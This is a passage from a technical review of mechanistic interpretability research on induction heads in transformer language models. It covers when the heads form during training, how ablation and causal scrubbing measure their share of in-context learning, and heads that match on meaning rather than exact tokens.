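Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number the head learns, and σ maps α to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head behaves normally. When it is near 0, the key at "Dursley" describes the "Mr" before it. A query for "Mr" then matches the key at "Dursley" directly, so one layer is enough and the head no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

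The predicted effect of smearing the keys depends on what causes the jump. If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models should now go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If induction heads are one of several large contributors, part of the improvement in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues found that the one-layer model with smeared keys developed in-context learning, unlike the ordinary one-layer model, and that the two-layer model with smeared keys changed earlier than the ordinary one.

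The jump occurred in a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine, once the keys contained the previous token. This somewhat weakens the idea that the real cause is learning to combine layers. A 2026 review by Barez and colleagues cites the experiment as causal evidence of a kind that no single snapshot of a model could provide. That seems right for the smallest models.

The smeared-key experiment adds little evidence about larger models. Olsson and colleagues present its results only for one and two layers, and they conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which leaves open what else a bigger model might use. The experiment also doesn't test whether the mechanism changes later in training. Besides enabling induction, smearing the keys lets every head respond to pairs of neighbouring tokens, which might help it look up things other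 than exact repeats.

A much larger experiment gives some idea of how far such side effects can reach. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying component to the output of otherwise ordinary models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. At each position the component points to earlier positions and proposes the tokens there, and the model learns how much weight to give the proposal. Their reason for expecting this to help was that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu already appear somewhere in the preceding 4,000 or so tokens. (An induction head needs a repeated pair, which is a stricter condition.)

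In the 1.7-billion-parameter comparisons, the modified models reached the ordinary models' final loss with 1.25 to 2 times less training. They also relied on fewer induction heads. But their loss fell even on tokens where the copying component was hardly used. Godey and Artzi's explanation is that the output layer of an ordinary model heavily compresses the training signal on its way back to the rest of the network, and the new component gives the signal a second route. Smeared keys work differently and might not improve predictions unrelated to copying, but the result is a reason to be careful about crediting induction with every gain from making induction easier.

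### When the heads form, and why so suddenly

The figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens belongs to the way Olsson and colleagues trained their models. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of batch size, the number of texts in each update, and context size, the number of tokens in each text. They then fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

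tokens ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 46 million tokens. The formula's predictions correlate at 0.986 with the observed values for models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size did not matter, which agrees with Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes jump in the same training window.

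The formula doesn't reproduce that window. The small models processed about a million tokens per update with a context of 8,192, or about 128 texts if each filled the context. With those values, the formula puts the start of the window at roughly 370 million tokens, while Olsson and colleagues report 1 billion. Some of the difference may come from Olsson and colleagues raising the learning rate slowly, and some from Aoyama and colleagues dating the heads from the first sign of a rise.

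Aoyama and colleagues also varied how many of the training texts contained a repeated token pair. With more repetition, the heads developed faster once they had started and ended up stronger, but there was no significant effect on when they started. The heads never formed if too few texts contained a repeat or if the context was 16 tokens or shorter. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* similarly reports no such shift in loss when training removes the incentive to copy.

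None of this explains why the change is abrupt when the training data stay the same throughout. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training, a technique they call clamping, to see how quickly the model learns the rest of the computation. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to form an induction head, and found that properties of the data affect the timing of the change through these circuits. Their model learned to label items from examples in its context, which is closer to few-shot learning than to predicting ordinary text.

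Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar picture mathematically in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They simplified a two-layer transformer and its task until 19 numbers described everything training could change, and found that only three account for the induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head would. Another makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches it, and the third copies that label to the output. They proved that the three always emerge in the same order.

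A chain like this can produce a sudden jump from gradual changes. As a rough illustration, suppose the circuit's strength is the product of the strengths of its three parts. If each part grows from 0.2 to 0.8, the circuit goes from 0.8% to 51% of full strength, a 64-fold increase. While the other parts are weak, improving any one of them hardly lowers the loss, so the gradient on it is small.

*Embryology of a Language Model (2025)* reports measurements on a small two-layer model that fit this account. The prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score changed mostly in a single stage of training, beginning at about update 8,500. But the link through which the induction heads read the previous-token heads' output had been growing since about update 2,000. Olsson and colleagues' window may therefore mark when a long preparation starts to lower the loss. That makes simultaneity a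 weaker clue than it seems, because anything else that depends on the same preparation could start to lower the loss at about the same time.

Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in a toy task, the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. In natural text, however, Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads appeared after fewer updates when contexts were longer. A longer context adds wrong items to choose from in both settings, but in natural text it also adds tokens per update and repeated pairs, which seem to outweigh the added difficulty. A theorem about a simplified task is therefore useful for explaining why the change is sudden, but a poor guide to when it will happen in a real model.

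*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution (2025)* retrained the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, and saved a snapshot every 100 updates for the first 20,000. Using synthetic sequences with repeated segments, it measured how strongly the losses on different segments rose and fell together under small random changes to the parameters. This link strengthened between repeated segments right after the induction heads' scores began to rise, but stayed flat between segments that did not repeat. This order is expected if the heads cause the change in loss, and the snapshots are close enough together to show it.

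Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data without changing the architecture. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to a particular head, and used these estimates to select up to 10% of the samples in the period when induction heads form. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with those samples deleted or duplicated. Deleting them delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and near-nonsense strings. They were spread evenly over training, so no particular batch triggers the phase change.

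The in-context learning score moved in step with the heads in both directions, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence for the link. This is better evidence than watching an ordinary training run, and it avoids the side effects of a new architecture. It is less reliable as a measure of the heads' share, because a model trained on text full of repeats may also learn other ways of using its context. Chen and colleagues concede that such hidden common causes remain possible. Their score also compares the loss at token 500 with the average over the first 50 tokens, so it includes the steep early fall that the usual score, which starts at token 50, leaves out. The heads ended up about equally strong with either intervention, so the experiment mostly changed when they formed and doesn't measure how much of the score a finished model would lose without them.

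## Removing induction heads one at a time in small models

Ablation measures how much a trained model relies on its induction heads. Researchers remove one head and compare the model's losses on the same texts with and without it. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so the missing head must account for the whole change. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. They consider ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models the ablations cover.

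The 12 small models have one to six layers each and 504 heads in total. The researchers removed one head at a time from snapshots taken throughout training, and report more than 50,000 ablations. For each ablation, they recomputed the losses on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. That comes to at least 256 billion predictions, about 25 times the number of tokens that each small model trained on.

Olsson and colleagues did not run these ablations on their full-scale models because a complete set would have taken too much compute. Each head needs a separate run, and larger models have more heads and slower runs. They estimate that the compute grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters, because the compute per run grows as N and the number of heads as N^0.33. By that formula, a complete set for their 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much compute as for their 13-million-parameter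 model. The true ratio is probably higher, because their larger models have more heads in each layer as well as more layers. The number of heads grows 50-fold between these two models, from 32 to 1,600, rather than 10-fold as the formula implies, so the compute grows about 50,000-fold.

Removing only the induction heads, all at once, would have taken far less compute. Later studies of larger models, such as those by Yin and Steinhardt, remove heads in groups like this and often replace a head's output with its average instead of setting it to zero.

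### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

In a **full ablation**, the researchers run the model as usual up to the chosen head, then replace that head's output with zeros at every position. All later computation uses the changed vectors. Later heads form different queries and keys, so they may attend to different tokens, and may copy different content from the tokens they attend to.

A **pattern-preserving ablation** takes two runs:

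1. Run the intact model on the text. Save every head's attention pattern, which records how much each position attends to each earlier one, and discard the logits.
2. Run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the patterns saved from the first run.

If a head is removed while the attention patterns are held fixed, later heads attend to exactly the same tokens as in the intact model. What they copy can still change, because the removed head may have written some of it. If the model has MLP layers, their inputs change too.

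The choice of ablation method matters because the induction circuit has two heads. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr" again. Fully ablating the previous-token head removes the information that "Mr" came before "Dursley", so the induction head can't attend to "Dursley" and predict it again. Fully ablating the induction head also makes this prediction fail. Each head therefore seems responsible for the whole effect, and adding the two results would count it twice.

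With a pattern-preserving ablation of the previous-token head, the induction head keeps its attention pattern from the first run, so it still attends to "Dursley" and copies the name. The loss now rises only when the researchers remove the induction head. Olsson and colleagues use pattern-preserving ablations for all their main results and put the full ablations in an appendix. This avoids the double counting, but the effect they attribute to an induction head includes the contribution of the previous-token head that feeds it.

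*Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) shows how large the overlap can be. It describes zeroing each of the 16 heads of a small four-layer model, one at a time, without freezing any patterns. Once the model had learned its task, removing any one of the four first-layer heads raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats. These increases add up to more than 12 nats, but they can't be read as shares of a total. The first-layer heads read the input tokens for the rest of the model, so much of the later computation probably fails whichever of them is missing.

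### A head as a term in a sum

Freezing the patterns also makes it much simpler to work out what a head contributes. A head's output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · M · x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j, A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and M is a matrix that depends only on the head's parameters. Normally the vectors also determine A, through the queries and keys, and that step is not linear. Once A is just a table of saved numbers, the output is a weighted sum of the vectors, and doubling the vectors doubles the output. Elhage and colleagues call this the "freezing attention patterns trick". The rest of an attention-only model consists of additions and matrix multiplications, apart from a normalisation step, so the logits become a sum of separate terms.

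A two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has 169 of these terms. One is the direct term, which goes from the current token to the logits without passing through any head. Single heads contribute 24 terms, and pairs, in which a second-layer head copies part of a first-layer head's output, contribute 144. Each head appears in its own term and in 12 pairs. A pattern-preserving ablation of one head subtracts those 13 terms from the logits and leaves the other 156 unchanged.

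The direct term depends only on the current token, so it can't use earlier text. All in-context learning in an attention-only model must therefore come from terms that contain heads. This is why Olsson and colleagues regard ablation with frozen patterns as a principled way to divide in-context learning among the model's heads.

Large pair terms would complicate the division among heads, since each belongs to two heads. Elhage and colleagues measured how much such terms matter in a two-layer model by adding terms back in stages. They saved the attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the vectors in its place. The loss in this run shows the effect of the direct term alone. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which brings in the single-head terms but no pairs, and another run brought in the pairs. The pairs lowered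 the loss only slightly. Among the single heads, they concluded that those in the second layer, which include the induction heads, were the ones to study.

In Olsson and colleagues' attention-only models, the induction heads form in the last layer. No later head uses their output, so full and pattern-preserving ablation must give the same result for them. The choice of method can affect the results only for heads in earlier layers, which the researchers use for comparison.

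The subtraction is approximate because of layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position before the model converts it into logits. If removing a head makes the vector shorter, the normalisation scales up the other heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations. In a real model, the rescaling can make a head look less important than it is, because the remaining heads' larger outputs partly compensate for its removal.

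### Two ways to score the damage

Olsson and colleagues summarise each ablation with two numbers, one of which is the change in the in-context learning score. This score can rise or fall when a model gets worse.

The other number compares the damage with the phase change, using the before-and-after vector v. The researchers take the same 10,000 tokens and compute how much the loss on each one changes when they remove the head:

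a_i = L_i(head removed) − L_i(intact)

Olsson and colleagues then take the dot product of the two lists, a · v, which is the sum of a_i × v_i over all tokens. A negative result means that removing the head pushes the losses back towards their values before the phase change. The researchers report negative values for induction heads.

In the three-token example used earlier, v was roughly (−0.98, −0.07, +0.20), and the phase change had a length of about 3.07. If removing one head changes the losses by (+2.0, +0.1, −0.3), the dot product with v is about −2.0. Undoing the phase change completely would give −3.07, so removing this head undoes about two thirds of it. If removing another head changes the losses by (0, +3.0, +1.0), the total damage is greater, but the dot product is about zero because the pattern of loss changes across tokens is unrelated to that of the phase change.

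The two measures can disagree because the dot product counts increases in loss at every position. If removing a head raised the loss equally at tokens 50 and 500, the score would stay the same, but the dot product could still be strongly negative.

However, removing a head that does no copying can also give a negative dot product. The phase change lowered the average loss, so most of the weight in v is probably on tokens that became easier to predict. Removing any head that is useful on many kinds of text would raise the loss on many of those tokens and give a negative value. The size of the value therefore matters more than its sign, and is ideally given as a fraction of the length of the whole change, as in the example.

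### What Olsson and colleagues found in attention-only models

Almost all of the in-context learning in the small attention-only models appeared to come from induction heads. Removing an induction head lowered the in-context learning score. Removing a head of another kind usually raised it, because those heads mainly help the model predict tokens that it could otherwise copy from the context.

This held from the start of the phase change until the end of training, so the ablations give no evidence that another mechanism took over later in these models.

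Olsson and colleagues also argue that in two-layer models, the only plausible source of in-context learning besides induction heads is a cruder kind of copying head. One-layer models have these heads too but show much less in-context learning, so they are unlikely to explain the difference between one- and two-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues based their judgement of "almost all" on removing many heads one at a time, and never removed all the induction heads together. They acknowledge that if two heads do similar work, removing only one may not show how important it is.

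### How two heads can hide each other

Suppose a model predicts the next token from 1,000 options. The 999 wrong tokens have a logit of 0, and two heads each add 10 to the logit of the right one. With both heads, that logit is 20 and the loss is ln(1 + 999 × e^−20), or about 0.000002 nats. With one head, the loss is ln(1 + 999 × e^−10), or about 0.04 nats. With neither, all the tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

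Removing either head alone raises the loss by 0.04 nats, while removing both raises it by 6.9. Adding the two separate increases gives about 0.09 nats, just over 1% of the increase from removing both heads together.

Removing a head always subtracts 10 from the right token's logit, as linearity implies. The mismatch comes from converting logits into loss. When one head has already made the right token almost certain, another 10 logits barely lower the loss.

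Two heads that each add 3 logits instead of 10 give a very different result:

| Logits each head adds | Loss with both heads | Rise in loss, one head removed | Rise in loss, both removed | Two single rises as a share of the joint rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.04 | 6.9 | 1% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 95% |

Because heads can be redundant, removing them one at a time underestimates their total contribution most on tokens the model predicts with the most certainty. For induction heads, these are probably tokens in long passages that repeat word for word, which is also where induction heads work best. On tokens that are hard for the model to predict, removing heads one at a time gives nearly the right total.

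Layer normalisation can hide even more of a head's effect. If removing one of the 10-logit heads caused the normalisation to raise the other's contribution from 10 to 15 logits, the loss would rise by only 0.0003 nats instead of 0.04. Rushing and Nanda use the term self-repair for a model partly making up for a removed component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites their work as attributing part of self-repair to this rescaling.

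Other parts of a model can also respond to the removal. In the circuit GPT-2 uses to choose between two names in a sentence, removing the heads that copy the right name activates a backup head and weakens the heads that suppress that name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this suppression is already present in the intact model. On that account, some heads suppress the output of others and do so less when there is less to suppress, which looks like repair. Either way, the measured effect of removing a head is smaller than its contribution in the intact model.

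One remedy is to change the order of removal. In the example with 10 logits, removing the first head raises the loss by 0.04 nats, but then removing the other raises it by nearly 6.9. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* describes concurrent work by Gong and colleagues that finds backup components this way, by removing the main components and then looking for others whose removal now has a larger effect.

In attention-only models, the effect of redundancy on the result depends on the number of induction heads. The two-layer models that Scherlis's group trained often had just one, so no other induction head could compensate for its removal. Deeper models have more heads, so more of them could be duplicates. If induction heads mostly duplicate one another, removing them one at a time understates their contribution, and the conclusion that they supply almost all in-context learning still holds. But other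 heads could also duplicate one another, so their contribution may be understated too, and single ablations can't rule that out.

### Why MLP layers weaken the conclusion

The small models with MLP layers gave essentially the same results. Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as clear evidence that induction heads increase in-context learning in these models too, but they call the evidence that induction heads are its *main* source only "suggestive."

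The argument from linearity fails in models with MLP layers, because an MLP layer is not linear even when every attention pattern is frozen. In-context learning may also come from heads and MLP layers working together. The effect of removing a head then depends on what the MLP layers do with its output, so there are no longer separate terms to divide among the heads.

Olsson and colleagues describe two ways that removing a head can give misleading results. One is that the removal can break an MLP layer even if the head plays no meaningful part in what the layer computes. Suppose, as a toy example, that a neuron (one of the units in an MLP layer) passes on its input when the input is positive and gives zero otherwise. A head adds 2 to that input on every text, and the rest of the model adds a value between −1 and 1 that carries the information. With the head, the input runs from 1 to 3 and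 all the information gets through. Without it, the input runs from −1 to 1 and the neuron gives zero for every negative value, so half of the signal is lost even though the head's output carried no information about the text.

Setting a head's output to zero gives later layers inputs unlike any they saw in training, and *Marginals Before Conditionals* includes a similar caveat about its own results. Replacing the head's output with its average, 2, would avoid this problem.

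Ablation can also understate a head's importance. Two heads might provide the same information to an MLP layer that works reasonably well with either one. Removing either head alone would then have little effect, even though the layer needs one of them. Ablating a head in a model with MLP layers can therefore overstate or understate its importance, and the result alone isn't enough to tell which.

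The position of the induction heads makes this worse. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, they tend to form in the second-to-last layer, so their output passes through MLP layers and another layer of heads before reaching the logits. Even a head in the last layer of a standard transformer has an MLP layer after it.

### Results that don't fit

Olsson and colleagues list several results they can't explain. In one, a head in the six-layer attention-only model develops in the second half of training and is not an induction head by their tests, but removing it has much the same effect as reversing the phase change, as measured by the before-and-after vector.

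The head may be useful on many kinds of text, which would be enough to give a negative dot product. Or the tests may have misclassified it. The researchers accidentally left the start token out of the copying test, and they note that without that token, some heads that match prefixes on real text would get unusually low scores on the test sequences. They also reduced weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, about halfway through training, which might have allowed a new head to develop. But the other small models had the same change, and Olsson and colleagues don't mention such a head in them.

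In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one induction head increases the in-context learning score, the opposite of the effect of removing any of the others. This could happen if the head helps more around token 50 than around token 500, or if it counteracts other heads on ordinary text, regardless of what it does on random tokens. The same model's loss also spiked during training, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

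In the four-layer model with MLP layers, the effects of removing heads were much less "peaky" than in any other model, meaning fewer heads stood out from the rest. This could be because several heads back one another up, or because the model relies less on induction.

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, so their results can't show whether the odd heads are typical of models of that size or would disappear if the same model were retrained from a different random start.

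## How much of an induction head's effect is literal copying

When researchers remove an induction head, the loss rises by everything the head contributed, through induction or otherwise. They identify these heads on repeated random tokens, where continuing the earlier sequence is almost the only useful thing a head can do. On ordinary text, the same head may do other things. The share of in-context learning lost with the induction heads can therefore be larger than the share due to literal copying, which means predicting B after A because B followed A earlier.

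### Replacing a head's attention with the rule

One way to isolate the literal rule is to leave the head in place and change only where it attends. Researchers discard the head's real attention pattern and substitute the pattern that the rule would give. They then compare three losses on the same texts: with the intact model, with the head removed, and with the idealised pattern. The recovered loss is

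recovered = (L_removed − L_idealised) / (L_removed − L_intact)

For example, suppose the loss is 3.00 nats with the head intact, 3.20 with the head removed, and 3.07 with the idealised pattern. The rule then recovers 0.13 of the 0.20 nats, or 65%.

Scherlis's group at Redwood Research used this measure in the replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. For the induction head, the simple rule recovered about 65%, and longer matches recovered another 10%.

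That leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, but the missing part may still be copying. Suppose "Mr" has occurred three times in a text, followed by a different name each time. The idealised pattern may divide its attention among the three names differently from the real head. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B favour the most recent match and others the earliest, and that some also take into account the tokens before the match. An idealised pattern that weights the matches differently from the real head would recover less than 100% of the effect, even for a head that only copied.

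The 65% could also overstate the effect of literal copying. Scherlis's group replaced only the attention pattern, so the head still used its own parameters to turn the attended token into a prediction. They report that this step includes some fuzzy matching, in which the head also favours tokens similar in meaning to the one it attends to. The recovered loss may include some benefit from this matching.

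### Causal scrubbing

An idealised pattern can show that a head attends to roughly the right places, but not what information the head used to find them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a stricter test. Researchers hypothesise which inputs to a component matter, then run the model on the text of interest with every other input replaced by its value on a randomly chosen different text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

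The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives reasons against the simpler methods of setting the irrelevant inputs to zero or to their average. Both may be values the component never produces. If a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, for instance, their average is at the centre, where no real output falls. Zeroing can also hide a component's importance when the model has a backup. In the appendix's hypothetical example, a model learned during training to switch to a spare component whenever the main one output zero. Zeroing the main component triggers the switch, so the loss rises little. If the main component instead produces a plausible value computed from the wrong text, the model doesn't switch, and the loss rises.

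Redwood's researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. In the textbook account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its keys depend only on what the previous-token head wrote, and the content it copies depends only on the token it attends to.

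The researchers tested this only at positions where induction was likely to be useful. To find these positions, they compared two simple predictors across a large body of text. One used only how often each token follows another in general. The other also raised the probability of any token that had followed the current one earlier in the same text. The researchers kept the tokens after which the second predictor did better on average. The selection did not depend on which token came next at a given position, so it included positions where induction gives the wrong answer.

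At these positions the intact model's loss was 0.160 nats, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from a different text. The table shows how much of this 0.053-nat difference each hypothesis recovered when the researchers tested the query, key and content both separately and together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Content | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
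| Adds the average effect of every first-layer head at the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also allows for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

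The textbook account recovered only 35%. Redwood's researchers were not surprised, and some researchers behind the induction heads paper guessed somewhere near that figure when asked.

Most of the improvement came from a better description of how the heads find a match. Several first-layer heads attend heavily to their own position, which transforms the token there predictably, and the induction heads rely on both the transformed version and the original. Matching on three tokens helped for the same reason longer matches did in Scherlis's test. Three first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Since every copy contributes the same information, the researchers could treat these heads as attending only to the current token. The previous-token head has exceptions too, and often attends elsewhere after tokens such as "a", "an" or certain quotation marks.

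The highest figure, 91%, comes from one of the less informative hypotheses, which leaves the previous-token head and the three copy-matching heads running normally without stating what they do. A hypothesis that left every input in place would recover 100% and explain nothing, so recovered loss means little unless the hypothesis is also specific. The final version recovers 89% and is more specific. So at positions where copying is likely to help, these two heads mostly do induction, though they match on more than the single preceding token.

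### The same heads on all tokens

Percentages of recovered loss depend on the baseline. In its appendix, *Causal scrubbing* describes a general version of the measure whose baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the model's predictions. That loss is very high, and if it were 5 nats here, the textbook account would recover over 99% instead of 35% in the same experiment. The appendix cautions that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and can be negative or above 100%.

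Errors can also cancel out in the average loss. If a hypothesis makes the loss one nat too high on one token and one nat too low on another, the average is still right. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues avoided this in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) by averaging the absolute difference at each token. They studied a two-layer model of the same design, also with two induction heads, and measured all of the first 300 tokens of each text, not only those where induction tends to help.

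Path patching is a simpler relative of causal scrubbing. Researchers list the routes from the input tokens to the induction heads, then replace the information on every route they consider unimportant. The textbook routes explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding the first-layer heads' attention to the relevant token raised this to 48.6%, and matching on three tokens raised it to 55.2%.

To see what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at the tokens on which their simplified model differed from the real one. One text mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the real model predicted "Folk", so the simplified model, which was worse at induction, had a lower loss on "Jazz". But the simplified model had a higher loss on repeated words such as "Newport". Induction can't explain this, because the words before "Newport"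 need not repeat.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues propose that one of the two heads also does what they call parroting. The head attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, such as names, and raises their probability whatever the current token is. In literal induction, whether the head attends to an earlier token depends on the token before it, and the earlier token itself affects only what the head copies. When the researchers let that head's attention depend on the earlier token itself, the explained proportion rose from 55.2% to 73.5%.

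They also tested the three-token account, without parroting, on two subsets of the data. Their figures imply that it explained about 76% of the heads' effect where induction helps, but only 46% where copying some earlier token helps, whether or not induction would pick it. (These are rough values. The same comparison implies 44% for the full dataset, which doesn't match the 55.2% they report elsewhere.)

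Crude copying complicates the ablation results for small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues argued that in a two-layer model, the only plausible alternative to induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning is a cruder kind of copying head. But a single head can do both, and if it does, ablating it also removes the crude copying, and the whole effect is counted as induction.

These percentages are not shares of a head's effect that must add up to 100%. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, the measure tests whether some of the routes are sufficient. For example, if five identical components decide a prediction by majority vote, any three reproduce it perfectly, and the other two then seem to add nothing.

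### Heads that match on meaning

In larger models, some heads that pass the random-token test match on much more than exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues present three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model, all of which count as induction heads by their definition:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
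| Category matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Olsson and colleagues showed the translation head the same sentence in English, French and German. During translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differed. The head didn't always raise the probability of the translated word directly. They guess that later layers process its output further, which would fit its low copying score.

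"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests its category-matching head on a made-up list. Each line names a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and ends with a number for that combination. "April fish" gets 0 and "purple pineapple" gets 3. To predict the number, the head should attend to earlier lines with the same combination, even if they share no words with the current one. On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would put about 25% there if the four combinations were equally likely.

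Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways a single head could behave both literally and abstractly. It may match on similarity in general, with an exact repeat as the extreme case. Or it may match identical tokens when it acts on them directly and related meanings when it acts on the output of earlier layers, if those layers represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly.

These examples show that a head that passes a test on random tokens can do more than literal copying, which removes an obvious objection to the claim that induction heads matter for in-context learning in general. The examples don't help to measure the heads' share of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues chose three heads from a model with 1,600 and describe the examples as anecdotal. They measured attention but didn't remove the heads, so the examples don't show how much the abstract matching reduces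 loss or how often it is needed in ordinary text.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, has since described the mechanism of one such head in a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The head is active in rhyming verse. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, although "gleam" had not appeared before. The researchers broke the attention score into interpretable parts and found that the head matches the "ee" sound at the end of a line, whereas a literal induction head would match a token. The head then copies in the ordinary way, raising the probability of a line break. They also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, or kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

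Luger and colleagues also scored every head on literal induction, using ordinary text instead of random tokens. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in later layers match more loosely, and the literal score does not track the looser matching. A researcher who used that score to choose which heads to remove would miss some induction heads.

### Separate heads for tokens and words

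Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that literal and looser copying depend largely on different heads. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they measured how much each head's output raised the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence, which identifies token induction heads. They also measured how much it raised the probability of the *second* token of a word the model was about to repeat, before the model had produced the first. A head that helps with "ax" in "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", is probably carrying the whole word. They call such heads concept induction heads, and they found little overlap between the top heads of the two kinds.

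Feucht and colleagues tested what the heads do by replacing the heads' outputs with averages and asking the models to continue lists of ten words. Without the token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy random tokens. It could still copy English words after either removal. When the researchers removed 32 token heads and prompted the model to copy a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in the fourth, Pythia-6.9b.

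Token-copying heads and concept heads overlap somewhat. A few heads in Llama-2-7b attend both to the next token and to the end of the next word, and some concept heads in OLMo-2 copied single tokens earlier in training. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head, which is a head whose output encodes the task.

The most important result for measuring loss is that English copying survives the removal of token heads. When a text repeats a name, either kind of head can supply it, so removing only the token heads may barely raise the loss there. Their measured contribution would then be small, even though they can copy the name. This could happen often, since most repetition in real text is of meaningful words. Feucht and colleagues measured accuracy on word lists, not per-token loss, so their results don't show how large this effect is.

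### What counts as an induction head

*Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay by a researcher who had worked with Redwood, argues that people often select heads by their behaviour on random tokens and then assume that those heads work by the two-head mechanism, which doesn't fully describe even two-layer models. The researcher suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural text and use induction only when random tokens leave nothing else to use.

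The behavioural test can also miss heads. In a reply below the essay, its author describes heads in the smallest GPT-2 model that depend heavily on distant context but score low on the induction test. It was unclear whether these heads do some looser form of induction.

An invented example shows how much the definition of induction can change the result. Suppose a model has an in-context learning score of 0.40 nats, and removing every head that passes the random-token test lowers it to 0.16. Those heads account for 60% of the score. If putting them back with idealised, literal attention raises the score from 0.16 to 0.32, the literal rule accounts for 40%. If removing both the original group and the heads that match only on meaning lowers the score to 0.08, induction in the broad sense accounts for 80%. Induction heads therefore account for most of the model's in-context learning under the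 first and third definitions, but not under the second.

Olsson and colleagues' ablations correspond to the 60% figure because they select heads with a literal test but count everything those heads do. Their hypothesis about large models corresponds to the 80% figure because it includes circuits that match similar tokens. Evidence for the claim about the selected heads does not automatically support the broader hypothesis, and neither claim shows that literal copying accounts for most of the effect.

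The broad definition also needs a limit. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. On other text, it attends to whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copies it, much as an induction head would. If this head counts as an induction head, almost any head that retrieves content from earlier in a text might count too. Since only attention heads move information between positions, induction heads would then account for nearly all in-context learning by definition.

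A literal rule is easier to test because researchers can write it down, substitute it for the head's attention and measure the loss. Luger and colleagues couldn't do that for the multiple-choice head. Their best guess is that it has a single behaviour, but they couldn't describe that behaviour precisely enough to check it against every example.

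## Removing groups of induction heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads one at a time and only from small models, so their ablations can't show how much a large model relies on all its induction heads together. Other researchers have since removed whole groups of heads from models with up to 66 billion parameters, but most of them tested how well the model performed a set of tasks. Two studies, one by Yin and Steinhardt and the other *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, also measured how the loss changed between early and late tokens, but the largest model in either has 7 billion parameters.

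### How a group removal works

Researchers score every head, then disable a fixed percentage with the highest scores in a single run. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so removing the top 1% disables about ten.

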